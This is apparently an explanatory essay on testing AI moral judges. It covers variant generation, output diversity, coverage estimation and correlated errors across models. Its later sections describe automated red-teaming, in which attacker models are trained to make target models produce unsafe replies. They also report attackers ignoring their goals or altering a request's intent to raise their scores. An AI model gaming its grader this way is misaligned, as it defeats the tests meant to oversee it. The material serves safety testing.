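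Many errors caused no disagreement among a model's programs. Across the 16 models, MBPP programs gave the wrong output 30 percent of the time on average, and 19 percent of the time on tasks where a model's programs never disagreed. For HumanEval, the figures were 11 and 5 percent. A few of these apparent errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions or mistaken reference programs, but the rest are stable errors.

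In ethics, the equivalent of the study would be asking a judge about the same dilemma ten times and looking for disagreement, which is how a tester measures the noise floor. The result is a good reason to do this, but it is weaker evidence about variants the judge writes, because the test inputs came from software that randomly altered the benchmark's own examples. Valentin and colleagues deliberately avoided inputs written by the models. They suspected that a model's programs might look better on inputs from the same model, though they didn't test this.

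### How varied one model's output is

A self-test runs out of new errors sooner when the generator writes fewer kinds of variant. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents evidence that language models repeat themselves even when a request allows almost any answer. In its main experiments, 25 models each gave 50 responses to requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time." Responses from the same model were usually very similar, and responses from different models often were too. Some passages matched word for word even when the request was paraphrased.

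In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept the measurements but dispute their interpretation. Both papers measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses by the same model, consistent with the original finding that similarity was typically above 0.8.

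But they also found that responses to the same request score as highly similar even when their ideas differ. For example, one response might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes just from answering the same request.

There is also no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large group of human writers might repeat one another as well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses on a small scale but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

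The output was still quite narrow when they counted ideas directly. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 percent involved a river. The responses contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 of these appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this is close to the worst case.

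These studies didn't measure variants of moral dilemmas, and a generator may write more varied responses about a quarrel than about time. But if it is equally repetitive, rare kinds of variant will often be missing from a batch. Only 7 of the 750 responses compared time to a book. A kind of variant this rare would appear in only 37 percent of batches of 50.

A tester might do better by asking once for a list of different kinds of change than by asking 50 times for one variant, because the model can then avoid what it has already listed. The metaphors offer some support, since most of the rare comparisons came from replies that listed several at once, though five of the 15 models produced most of those replies.

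Asking for originality had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. The poet prompt raised the *effective rank* of a single model's responses by 66 percent. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the responses' embeddings vary.

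The number of ideas hardly changed. Among the responses the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of responses the model could not classify also roughly doubled, which makes the comparison less certain. A generator told to be creative might likewise write variants that look more diverse but make the same few kinds of change, so a tester should count the kinds of change instead of measuring how similar the texts are.

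### Estimating the failures still to be found

A tester can estimate the chance that the generator's next variant will be of a new kind with *Good–Turing estimation*. The estimate is the share of variants so far whose kind has appeared exactly once, because kinds seen only once are the best clue to kinds not yet seen. If a tester sorts 200 variants by kind of change and six kinds appear only once, the estimate is 6/200, or 3 percent.

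The estimate is rough for small batches. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound that, with 95 percent confidence, puts an estimate from N independent samples within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N) of the true chance. That is about 36 percentage points for 200 variants and 5 points for 10,000. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors are smaller. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites a result that puts the mean squared error below 1/N, which implies a typical error of less than about 7 points for 200 variants. That limit is still more than twice the estimate of 3 percent.

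Böhme applied the method to *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find faults. He treated each path through the program as a biologist would treat a species, and counted a path that ended in a crash as a separate species. In one 12-hour run on an image-processing library, the fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

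The fuzzer had found no crashes, so counting crashes alone would have put the chance of finding one at zero, which is far too optimistic. But any crash would have been a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash. A moral self-test could use the same method by sorting variants by both the kind of change and whether the verdict flipped. A judge with no flips so far would still get an estimate above zero if some kinds of change had appeared only once.

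A related formula estimates how many species are missing altogether. If f₁ species appeared once and f₂ appeared twice in n samples, the estimated number still unseen is

((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose a judge has 200 flawed verdicts, split 60/40 as before, so the generator can expose 120 of them and can't expose the other 80. Each round of variants, one per dilemma, counts as a sample. After 20 rounds, the test has exposed about 105 flaws, about 32 of them exactly once and 34 exactly twice. The formula adds roughly 15, for an estimated total of about 120. This estimate omits the 80 flaws the generator can't expose.

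Böhme explains the limitation with examples from ecology. A net doesn't catch animals smaller than its mesh, and a light trap doesn't attract species that are insensitive to light. Estimates based on the catch apply only to animals that the trap could have caught. Similarly, if a generator never writes the tea dilemma from the girlfriend's side, the estimated chance of finding something new can fall almost to zero even though that version is still missing.

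The method also assumes that the generator keeps producing inputs in the same way. Many fuzzers don't, because they build on inputs that reached new code, much as a generator might revise variants that came close to flipping a verdict. Ten minutes into Böhme's run, the fuzzer had covered 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. Most of his other forecasts were within about a percentage point of the actual figure, especially after the first hour.

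Avestimehr and colleagues point out that Good–Turing applied to one batch estimates how much that batch has missed, not how much remains to be discovered. A kind of variant missing from today's batch may have appeared in yesterday's, or may be one that the filter would reject. Testers who work in batches should therefore pool them and remove unfair variants before counting. They should also remove stray flips, which often appear only once and so inflate the estimate.

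The estimates are more useful for deciding when to stop. After one day, Böhme's fuzzer had followed an estimated 98 percent of the paths it could reach, and six more days added only about two percentage points. A tester whose generator has reached that stage would do better to get the remaining variants from a different source.

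## Tests written by another model

When a generator stops finding new errors, the easiest replacement is another language model. The second model can write the variants, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did for the Reddit dilemmas, or act as the validity filter. It can also judge the original dilemma, so the tester can compare its verdict with the judge's.

Suppose the judge and the second model each get about 6 percent of dilemmas wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.36 percent of dilemmas, and the second model would catch 94 percent of the judge's mistakes.

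Engineers once had the same hope for software. In *N-version programming*, an idea from 1978, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system acts on the output that most of the programs produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), interest later came mostly from people working on safety-critical systems, partly because extra programs cost so much. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people are experimenting with it again. The older research explains why separate work doesn't produce independent errors, and one experiment measured how far the errors were from independent.

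### Why separately built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the fact that some cases are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the systems people might build that would fail on case x. If two systems are a random pick from that population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

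P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. Because it can't be negative, joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence, and equally common only when every case is equally hard.

Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 dilemmas are hard, and half of all models get each of them wrong. The other 9,000 are easy, and only 1 percent of models get each of them wrong. The judge will make about 590 errors, 500 on hard dilemmas and 90 on easy ones, and so will a second model. If their errors were independent, they would share about 35 of them. Instead, they will share about 251, nearly all on hard dilemmas. When the judge is wrong, the dilemma is probably a hard one, so the second model is also wrong 42.5 percent of the time instead of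 5.9 percent.

Rare errors aren't necessarily independent. Models that seldom err have strongly correlated errors if they err on the same few dilemmas. Errors can also be common but independent, as they would be if every dilemma misled 30 percent of models.

Taking a majority vote among more systems helps less than expected for the same reason. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. If their failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that failure rate. On cases where more than half of all systems fail, each added voter makes a wrong majority more likely. A poll of many models would therefore be least useful on a dilemma that most models get wrong, even though its result would look most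 certain there.

The formula assumes that two systems make errors independently on any given case. But language models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from one another's output, so their errors could overlap more than differences in difficulty between cases would explain.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several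 million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Programs also failed together when the students who wrote them had taken different classes. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

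About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Some of these came from shared misconceptions. For example, more than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, overlooked one of the two angles at which they do, 0 and 180 degrees. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's account. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may also contribute, because it removes the slips peculiar to one programmer and leaves the misconceptions that many share.

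The experiment used students and a single small problem, and supporters of N-version programming criticized it so strongly that the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had claimed only that extra versions may help less than they would if versions failed independently, not that they are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude from the wider literature that several versions are clearly somewhat more reliable than one, but that experts disagree about how much.

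### What a second generator has to do differently

The same reasoning applies to tests. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, let θ_A(i) be the chance that testing method A misses fault i, and θ_B(i) the chance that method B does. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

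The covariance is positive when the two methods tend to miss the same faults and negative when each is good at finding faults the other misses. If A and B are the same method, the covariance equals the variance of θ_A, so a second round of testing with it finds fewer faults than independence predicts. Two different methods can have a negative covariance, in which case they find more faults together than independence predicts.

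Suppose half of a judge's flawed verdicts show up when someone retells the story from the other side, and the other half show up when someone changes the question. The judge writes one batch of variants, which exposes 80 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second. The table shows what each possible second batch would add. Each would expose 50 percent of all the flawed verdicts if used alone.

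| Who writes the second batch | Storytelling flaws exposed | Question flaws exposed | All flaws exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second batch | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The judge again | 96% | 36% | 66% |
| A generator equally good at both kinds | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| A generator with the opposite strengths | 84% | 84% | 84% |

If the second generator is a different model but has the same strengths as the judge, the result is still 66 percent. A tester should therefore choose a second generator that finds what the judge misses, which a model from a different developer won't necessarily do. Littlewood and his co-authors consider negative covariance more plausible for testing methods than for whole programs, because testers can deliberately pick methods that target different faults.

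### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models) and Stanford's Helm (71 models). For every pair of models, they counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

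On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choices. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

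Choosing a model from another company helped only a little on Helm. When both models were wrong, two from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. According to the researchers' regression, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74 percent of the Helm questions they both miss. On HuggingFace, accuracy mattered less than the company or the underlying architecture. Better models may make more similar errors partly because ordinary training first removes the mistakes peculiar to one model, as Knight and Leveson suspected testing does, but the study did not test this.

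Some of the agreement comes from the test questions rather than from a shared mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. Even with a correct answer key, one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so two unrelated models would match more often than if they chose at random.

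A third dataset in Kim and colleagues' study is closer to moral judgment because it has no indisputable right answers. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an eccentric rating would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

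Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) for comparing how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

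*Observed agreement* is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each picks one according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. *Expected agreement* is the same chance for two independent models that have the same average confidence in the correct answer as the real ones. These independent models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong answers. A score of 0 means the real models agree as often as independent ones would, and the maximum is 1.

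For example, two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would, by chance, both be right on 64 percent and make the same mistake on about 1 percent, so they would agree on about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the higher their CAPA scores.

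A positive score doesn't prove that two models were trained alike. The expected agreement doesn't account for differences in question difficulty, and by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, separately built systems will agree more than expected whenever some questions are harder than others. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the upward trend, though, because Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

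### Errors a model repeats every time

Research on the errors that consistency checks miss is more encouraging about second models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in substance, every time it is asked. They took a model's standard answer to a question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if the standard answer was wrong and all 15 meant the same thing.

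A self-consistent error meets a weaker condition than a stable error in a moral self-test, because self-consistency only requires the same error each time the model answers an unchanged question. Some self-consistent errors would disappear if someone reworded the question.

The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Asking the same question again therefore reveals a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

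Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting errors in four models. One method samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Its AUROC is the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. This was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since the researchers had selected errors on which the answers didn't vary. A more informative result is that asking a model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, with scores between 0.53 and 0.75.

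Different models often made different self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. So the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. They trained one on the model that had answered and another on a second model that read the question and the answer, then combined the two scores. When they trained the probes on one of two question sets and tested them on the other, adding the second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

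Some of that gain probably came from the second model being more knowledgeable, because in those experiments the second model was always larger than the first. The researchers separated size from family in one comparison, on science questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered. Its own probe scored 0.825. Adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 if it came from the same family and 0.845 if it was a Llama model. With models ten times the size of Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.869 for the same family and 0.879 for Llama. Switching families added about 0.01, and replacing a small second model with a large one added about 0.03.

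A moral self-test couldn't easily copy this method, because training a probe requires access to the models' internal activity and many answers already marked right or wrong. A simpler approach is to ask the second model for its own verdict and look for disagreements.

### What a second verdict is worth

Kim and colleagues' 60 percent and Tan and colleagues' 9.6 percent are compatible because they cover different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted every question on which one model made a self-consistent error, including those the other model got right.

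Suppose a judge makes 100 stable errors, and a second model gets 70 of those dilemmas right. It gets the other 30 wrong and gives the same wrong verdict as the judge on 18 of them. The two models agree on 60 percent of their joint errors, the same rate as on Helm, but the second model's verdict differs from the judge's on 82 of the 100 dilemmas.

A second model can expose some errors as a judge that it can't expose as a generator. If the first model's verdict on the tea dilemma is wrong in the same way across variations, new variations from a second model won't reveal the error. But a second model that judges the dilemma itself and doesn't make the same error can blame the man, and the tester can take the disagreement as a reason to look more closely.

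The earlier example with 10,000 dilemmas shows how much this might help. Assume there are only two possible verdicts. The judge makes 590 errors, and the second model disagrees with it on 339 of them, or 57 percent. That is much less than the 94 percent expected if the two models' errors were independent, but the judge might never have found these errors alone. The second model also makes 339 errors on dilemmas that the judge got right, so the judge was correct in half of the disagreements. Someone still has to decide which model is right, and in ethics even careful people may disagree about the answer.

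Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. The models agree on 9,322 dilemmas and are both wrong on 251 of those, or 2.7 percent. That is less than half the judge's overall error rate of 5.9 percent, but about seven times the 0.4 percent expected if the models' errors were independent.

The four studies of language models described above used exam and trivia questions or résumés, so models' moral errors could overlap more or less than these studies found. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. If mistakes have continued to converge as models have improved, the best current models would be worse second judges for one another than these results suggest.

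### Shared errors and shared habits

Two models can share a mistaken moral view and still write different variants. A second model that is also too quick to excuse the man might think of telling the story from the girlfriend's side when the judge didn't. The judge answers that variant itself, so its verdict can still flip. But a model that would blame the man may write the same small changes to the weather and the drink as the judge, and so expose nothing new.

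Shared errors matter most when the second model decides which variants are valid. If it has the same mistaken view of what affects blame as the judge, it will reject the same variants that would have exposed the mistake. Studies in which one model marks another's answers provide some indirect evidence. Kim and colleagues found that the marking model gave less accurate models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

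Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Models got higher marks the more their mistakes resembled the marker's, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship weakened but remained when they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

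These studies didn't ask models to compare two versions of a dilemma, so it is unknown how large the problem is for a validity filter. One precaution is to have both models filter the variants and discard only those that both reject. This keeps variants that the judge alone would have explained away, but it also lets in more unfair ones, because one model's mistaken acceptance is enough to keep a variant. A person could review the variants on which the models disagree.

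There is less evidence about whether different models share the same habits when they generate text. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did. The study includes the kind of human comparison that the work on metaphors about time lacked, and it suggests that a second model may widen coverage less than a second person would. But the finding may not apply to moral dilemmas, and similar text can still contain different kinds of change. CAPA doesn't answer the question either, because Goel and colleagues designed it for multiple-choice answers and regard free text as an open problem.

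None of these studies measured whether two generators' variants miss the same flaws in a judge, which is the overlap the covariance formula depends on. A tester can get a rough answer without an answer key by running three batches of equal size, two written by the judge and one by the second model. Suppose the judge's first batch produces fair, repeatable flips on 120 dilemmas. Its second batch adds flips on 15 new dilemmas, while the second model's batch adds 40. Fifteen of those 40 could have come from writing more variants, so changing the generator added about 25. If the second model's batch had also added only 15, the tester would have learned that the two models test the judge in much the same way, whatever their verdicts.

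## Generators trained to find failures

A second model may write different variants from the judge's, but it isn't trained on which ones work. Developers can also train a generator on its own results, so that it writes more variants like the ones that succeeded. They do this in *automated red-teaming*, where one model (the *attacker*) searches for inputs that make a target model (the *defender*) fail. The failure is usually a harmful reply, not a mistaken moral verdict.

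### The training loop

The attacker receives a goal, such as a type of harmful content that the defender should refuse to produce, and writes an input meant to elicit it. The defender replies, and a *grader*, usually another model, scores whether the reply is a failure. An algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make high-scoring inputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats many times. Training a model through scores in this way is called *reinforcement learning*.

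Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a simple scoring rule. The attacker writes 16 inputs for each goal. An input earns a reward r of 1 if the grader counts the reply as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The adjustment depends on the input's *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 inputs' rewards. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. The formula gives the same advantages whether the four successes are near copies or have nothing in common.

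In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, with a toxicity classifier as the grader. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues explain in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that an attacker trained this way overfits to the reward and writes nearly the same successful input over and over. An attacker that works from a few examples without this training writes more varied inputs, but they seldom succeed.

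### Why rewarding success alone narrows the search

Suppose a tester trains a generator to write variants of moral dilemmas and rewards it whenever a fair variant flips the judge's verdict. At first, half the variants retell the story from the other side and half change the question. The retellings flip 30 percent of verdicts and the changed questions flip 25 percent, mostly on different dilemmas. Assume for simplicity that each update scales each kind's share in proportion to its success rate. The ratio of retellings to changed questions then grows by a factor of 30/25, or 1.2, per update. Retellings make up 90 percent of the variants after 12 updates and 99 percent after 24.

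Over those 24 updates, the share of variants that flip a verdict rises only from 27.5 to 29.9 percent, while the generator almost stops producing the changed questions needed to reveal some errors. The reward is the same whether a flip exposes a familiar error or a new one, so it doesn't encourage the generator to keep using the less successful method.

Beutel and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first is to stop the attacker from choosing its own goals. Instead, a language model writes a long list of varied goals or extracts them from an existing collection of attacks. For each goal, it also writes a yes-or-no question for the grader. The attacker only has to search for an input that achieves the goal it receives.

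The second part is a reward for difference. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, sees its earlier ones, and earns more if the new attempt is unlike all of them:

difference reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

In one version, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that the reward depended on an attempt's style or method. They also penalised long inputs, because an attacker can raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

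They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe replies, three times with each method, and the table gives the averages. Diversity measures how far apart the embeddings of the inputs lie, and a score of 0 would mean the inputs were all alike.

| How the attacker works | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
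| Rewarded for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Given varied goals and rewarded for pursuing them | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Also rewarded for differing from its past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with only differences of style rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Rewarding success alone nearly eliminated diversity. Adding goals and a reward for difference recovered more than half of the untrained attacker's diversity but lowered success by about ten percentage points. Results varied considerably between training runs, so small differences between rows mean little. The scores can also overstate an attacker's diversity. The researchers thought the inputs in the third row looked fairly uniform, although their measured diversity was four times that of the attacker rewarded for success alone.

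The attackers also largely ignored their particular goals. The grader for this task averaged two scores, one for breaking a general safety policy and one for achieving the particular goal, and the attackers mostly raised the first. The attacker in the fourth row achieved its goal 15 percent of the time, and those in the last two rows did so 3 percent of the time. On another task, where only the particular goal counted, trained attackers succeeded on 32 to 42 percent of attempts and kept nearly all of the untrained attacker's diversity.

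A tester of moral judgments could divide the work in the same way. The goals would be kinds of change, such as a new narrator or a reversed question, and a variant would get no reward unless it made the requested change. Someone would still have to list the kinds of change, and the generator would not search beyond that list.

### One model in both roles

In *self-play*, the attacker and defender train together, so the attacker faces a target that keeps learning to resist it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system first released in June 2025. A single model plays both roles. As the attacker, it reasons privately about a request and rewrites it. As the defender, it reads only the rewritten request and answers. A separate classifier grades the exchange, and the results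 from both roles update the model's weights.

Apart from the training, this is close to a self-generated test. Liu and colleagues chose a single model both to save computing power and so that it could "surface and correct its own blind spots" instead of adapting to an outside attacker. They don't test the second reason directly, because they don't compare the single model with two separate models trained together.

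One experiment compared self-play with training an attacker alone against a fixed defender. GPT-4o classified about 250 attacks from each method, assigning every attack to one of 35 published tactics. The attacker trained alone used a single tactic for 86.3 percent of its attacks, while the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 29.8 percent.

To summarise the whole distribution, they calculate its entropy H from the share pₖ of each tactic, then convert it into an effective number of tactics:

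H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

effective number = 2ᴴ

If an attacker used four tactics equally often, H would be 2 and the effective number would be 4. The effective number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. Self-play therefore spread its attacks much more widely, but five of the 35 tactics on the list still accounted for 99 percent of them. The gap was smaller on harmless seed requests, where the effective numbers were about 4.9 and 3.3.

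This comparison can't show whether sharing weights helped. In self-play, the defender both shares the attacker's weights and keeps changing, and either difference could have made the attacks more varied. A changing defender wasn't sufficient by itself, because self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of any version, including the attacker trained alone.

Sharing weights can also prevent the attacker from writing some attacks. Llama-3.1-8B, which is known for refusing too much, refused to write 25 percent of the attacks as the attacker, while three Qwen models almost never refused. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model's safety training, which carries over into the attacking role. A moral self-test has the same weakness whenever the tendency that produces a mistaken verdict also affects how the model writes variants.

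In the same study, the attacker was meant to rewrite each request without changing its intent, harmful or harmless. When the attacker trained alone, the share of rewrites that kept the intent fell to around 60 percent, while its success rate stayed high. A generator rewarded for flipping judgments has a similar incentive to change the facts of a dilemma.

### Many separate defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, also uses self-play, but the attacker and its defenders have separate weights. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that the attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a collection of defenders that included GPT-5.5. The attacker was therefore identical to one of its targets at the start, but diverged from it during training. The researchers used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of one of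 its recent production models.

For each attempt, the system picks a task, a defender, a goal, and a part of the input that the attacker may change. The attacker can try drafts on the defender and see the results before it submits a final version. If automatic checks find that the attacker broke the rules, it gets no reward, however well the attack worked. This resembles a self-test with a validity filter, except that the filter also affects what the attacker learns.

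In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues report that including many defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. In one demonstration, they trained the attacker against nine fixed models and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to individual models.

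They also found that attackers trained without a learning defender worked mainly against the model they had trained against. That would matter less in a moral self-test, where the tester cares about only one judge. Such attackers were also more likely to settle on a few strategies, which is a greater concern, though the paper doesn't include the results for this finding.

Training seems to have extended what the attacker could find. On ten new tasks, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones. This held over three runs of each. But part of the advantage of such systems doesn't require training. In a separate experiment, an untrained attacker that saw the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

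The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied is weaker than the evidence that they work. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of the final model's attacks by reading them, and they give no count of strategies. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### When the narrowing appears

In two studies from November 2026, Tava tracked how varied an attacker's output was throughout training. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and the defender was a smaller Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, so they shared no weights. The attacker was rewarded only for success. After every two attacker updates, the defender was updated once to refuse the attacks that had worked.

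To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request. *Attack Diversity Retention* divides that average by its value before training:

retention = average distance now / average distance before training

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start. Tava counted diversity as reduced if the whole 95 percent confidence interval was below 0.75, a loss of more than a quarter, and the attacks were still effective.

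In the first study, three training runs ended after 24 updates with retention of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. None had met the criterion after 8 or 16 updates. Two runs first became more varied, with retention peaking at 1.41 and 1.66 before it fell. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4 percent to 58–85 percent, so a tester who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

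Part of the decline came from longer attacks, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72, and the confidence intervals were no longer entirely below 0.75. The attacks still became less varied, but the size of the decline is less certain.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause by training three attackers. One faced a defender that kept learning, one faced a frozen defender, and one faced a learning defender but itself learned at half the usual rate.

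| Condition | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | First update below 0.75 | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 16 | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 10 | 67% |
| Learning defender, attacker at half rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 19 | 53% |

After 12 updates, the attacker facing a frozen defender had lost half its spread, while the one facing a learning defender had lost only a tenth. By 24 updates, the two were almost equal. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates but did not prevent it. An attacker that learned more slowly narrowed even later, but it was also less successful.

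The length of the delay is uncertain because there was only one run in each condition. The first two attackers' retention differed by 0.16 after just two updates under identical settings. The learning-defender run may also have been unusually varied at the halfway point, since the three runs from the first study had retention of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after the same number of updates. The failure to prevent narrowing is better supported, since all four runs with a learning defender and a normal learning rate ended with retention between 0.55 and 0.64. But these runs all used the same two models, and each defender update was small, so more extensive defender training might do better.

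Liu and colleagues compared tactic counts using attacks sampled near one point in training, and Tava's results show that a large gap at one point can later close. But Self-RedTeam trains both roles in every cycle, and its attacks stayed varied throughout the training that Liu and colleagues measured. Each finding could be right for its own system.

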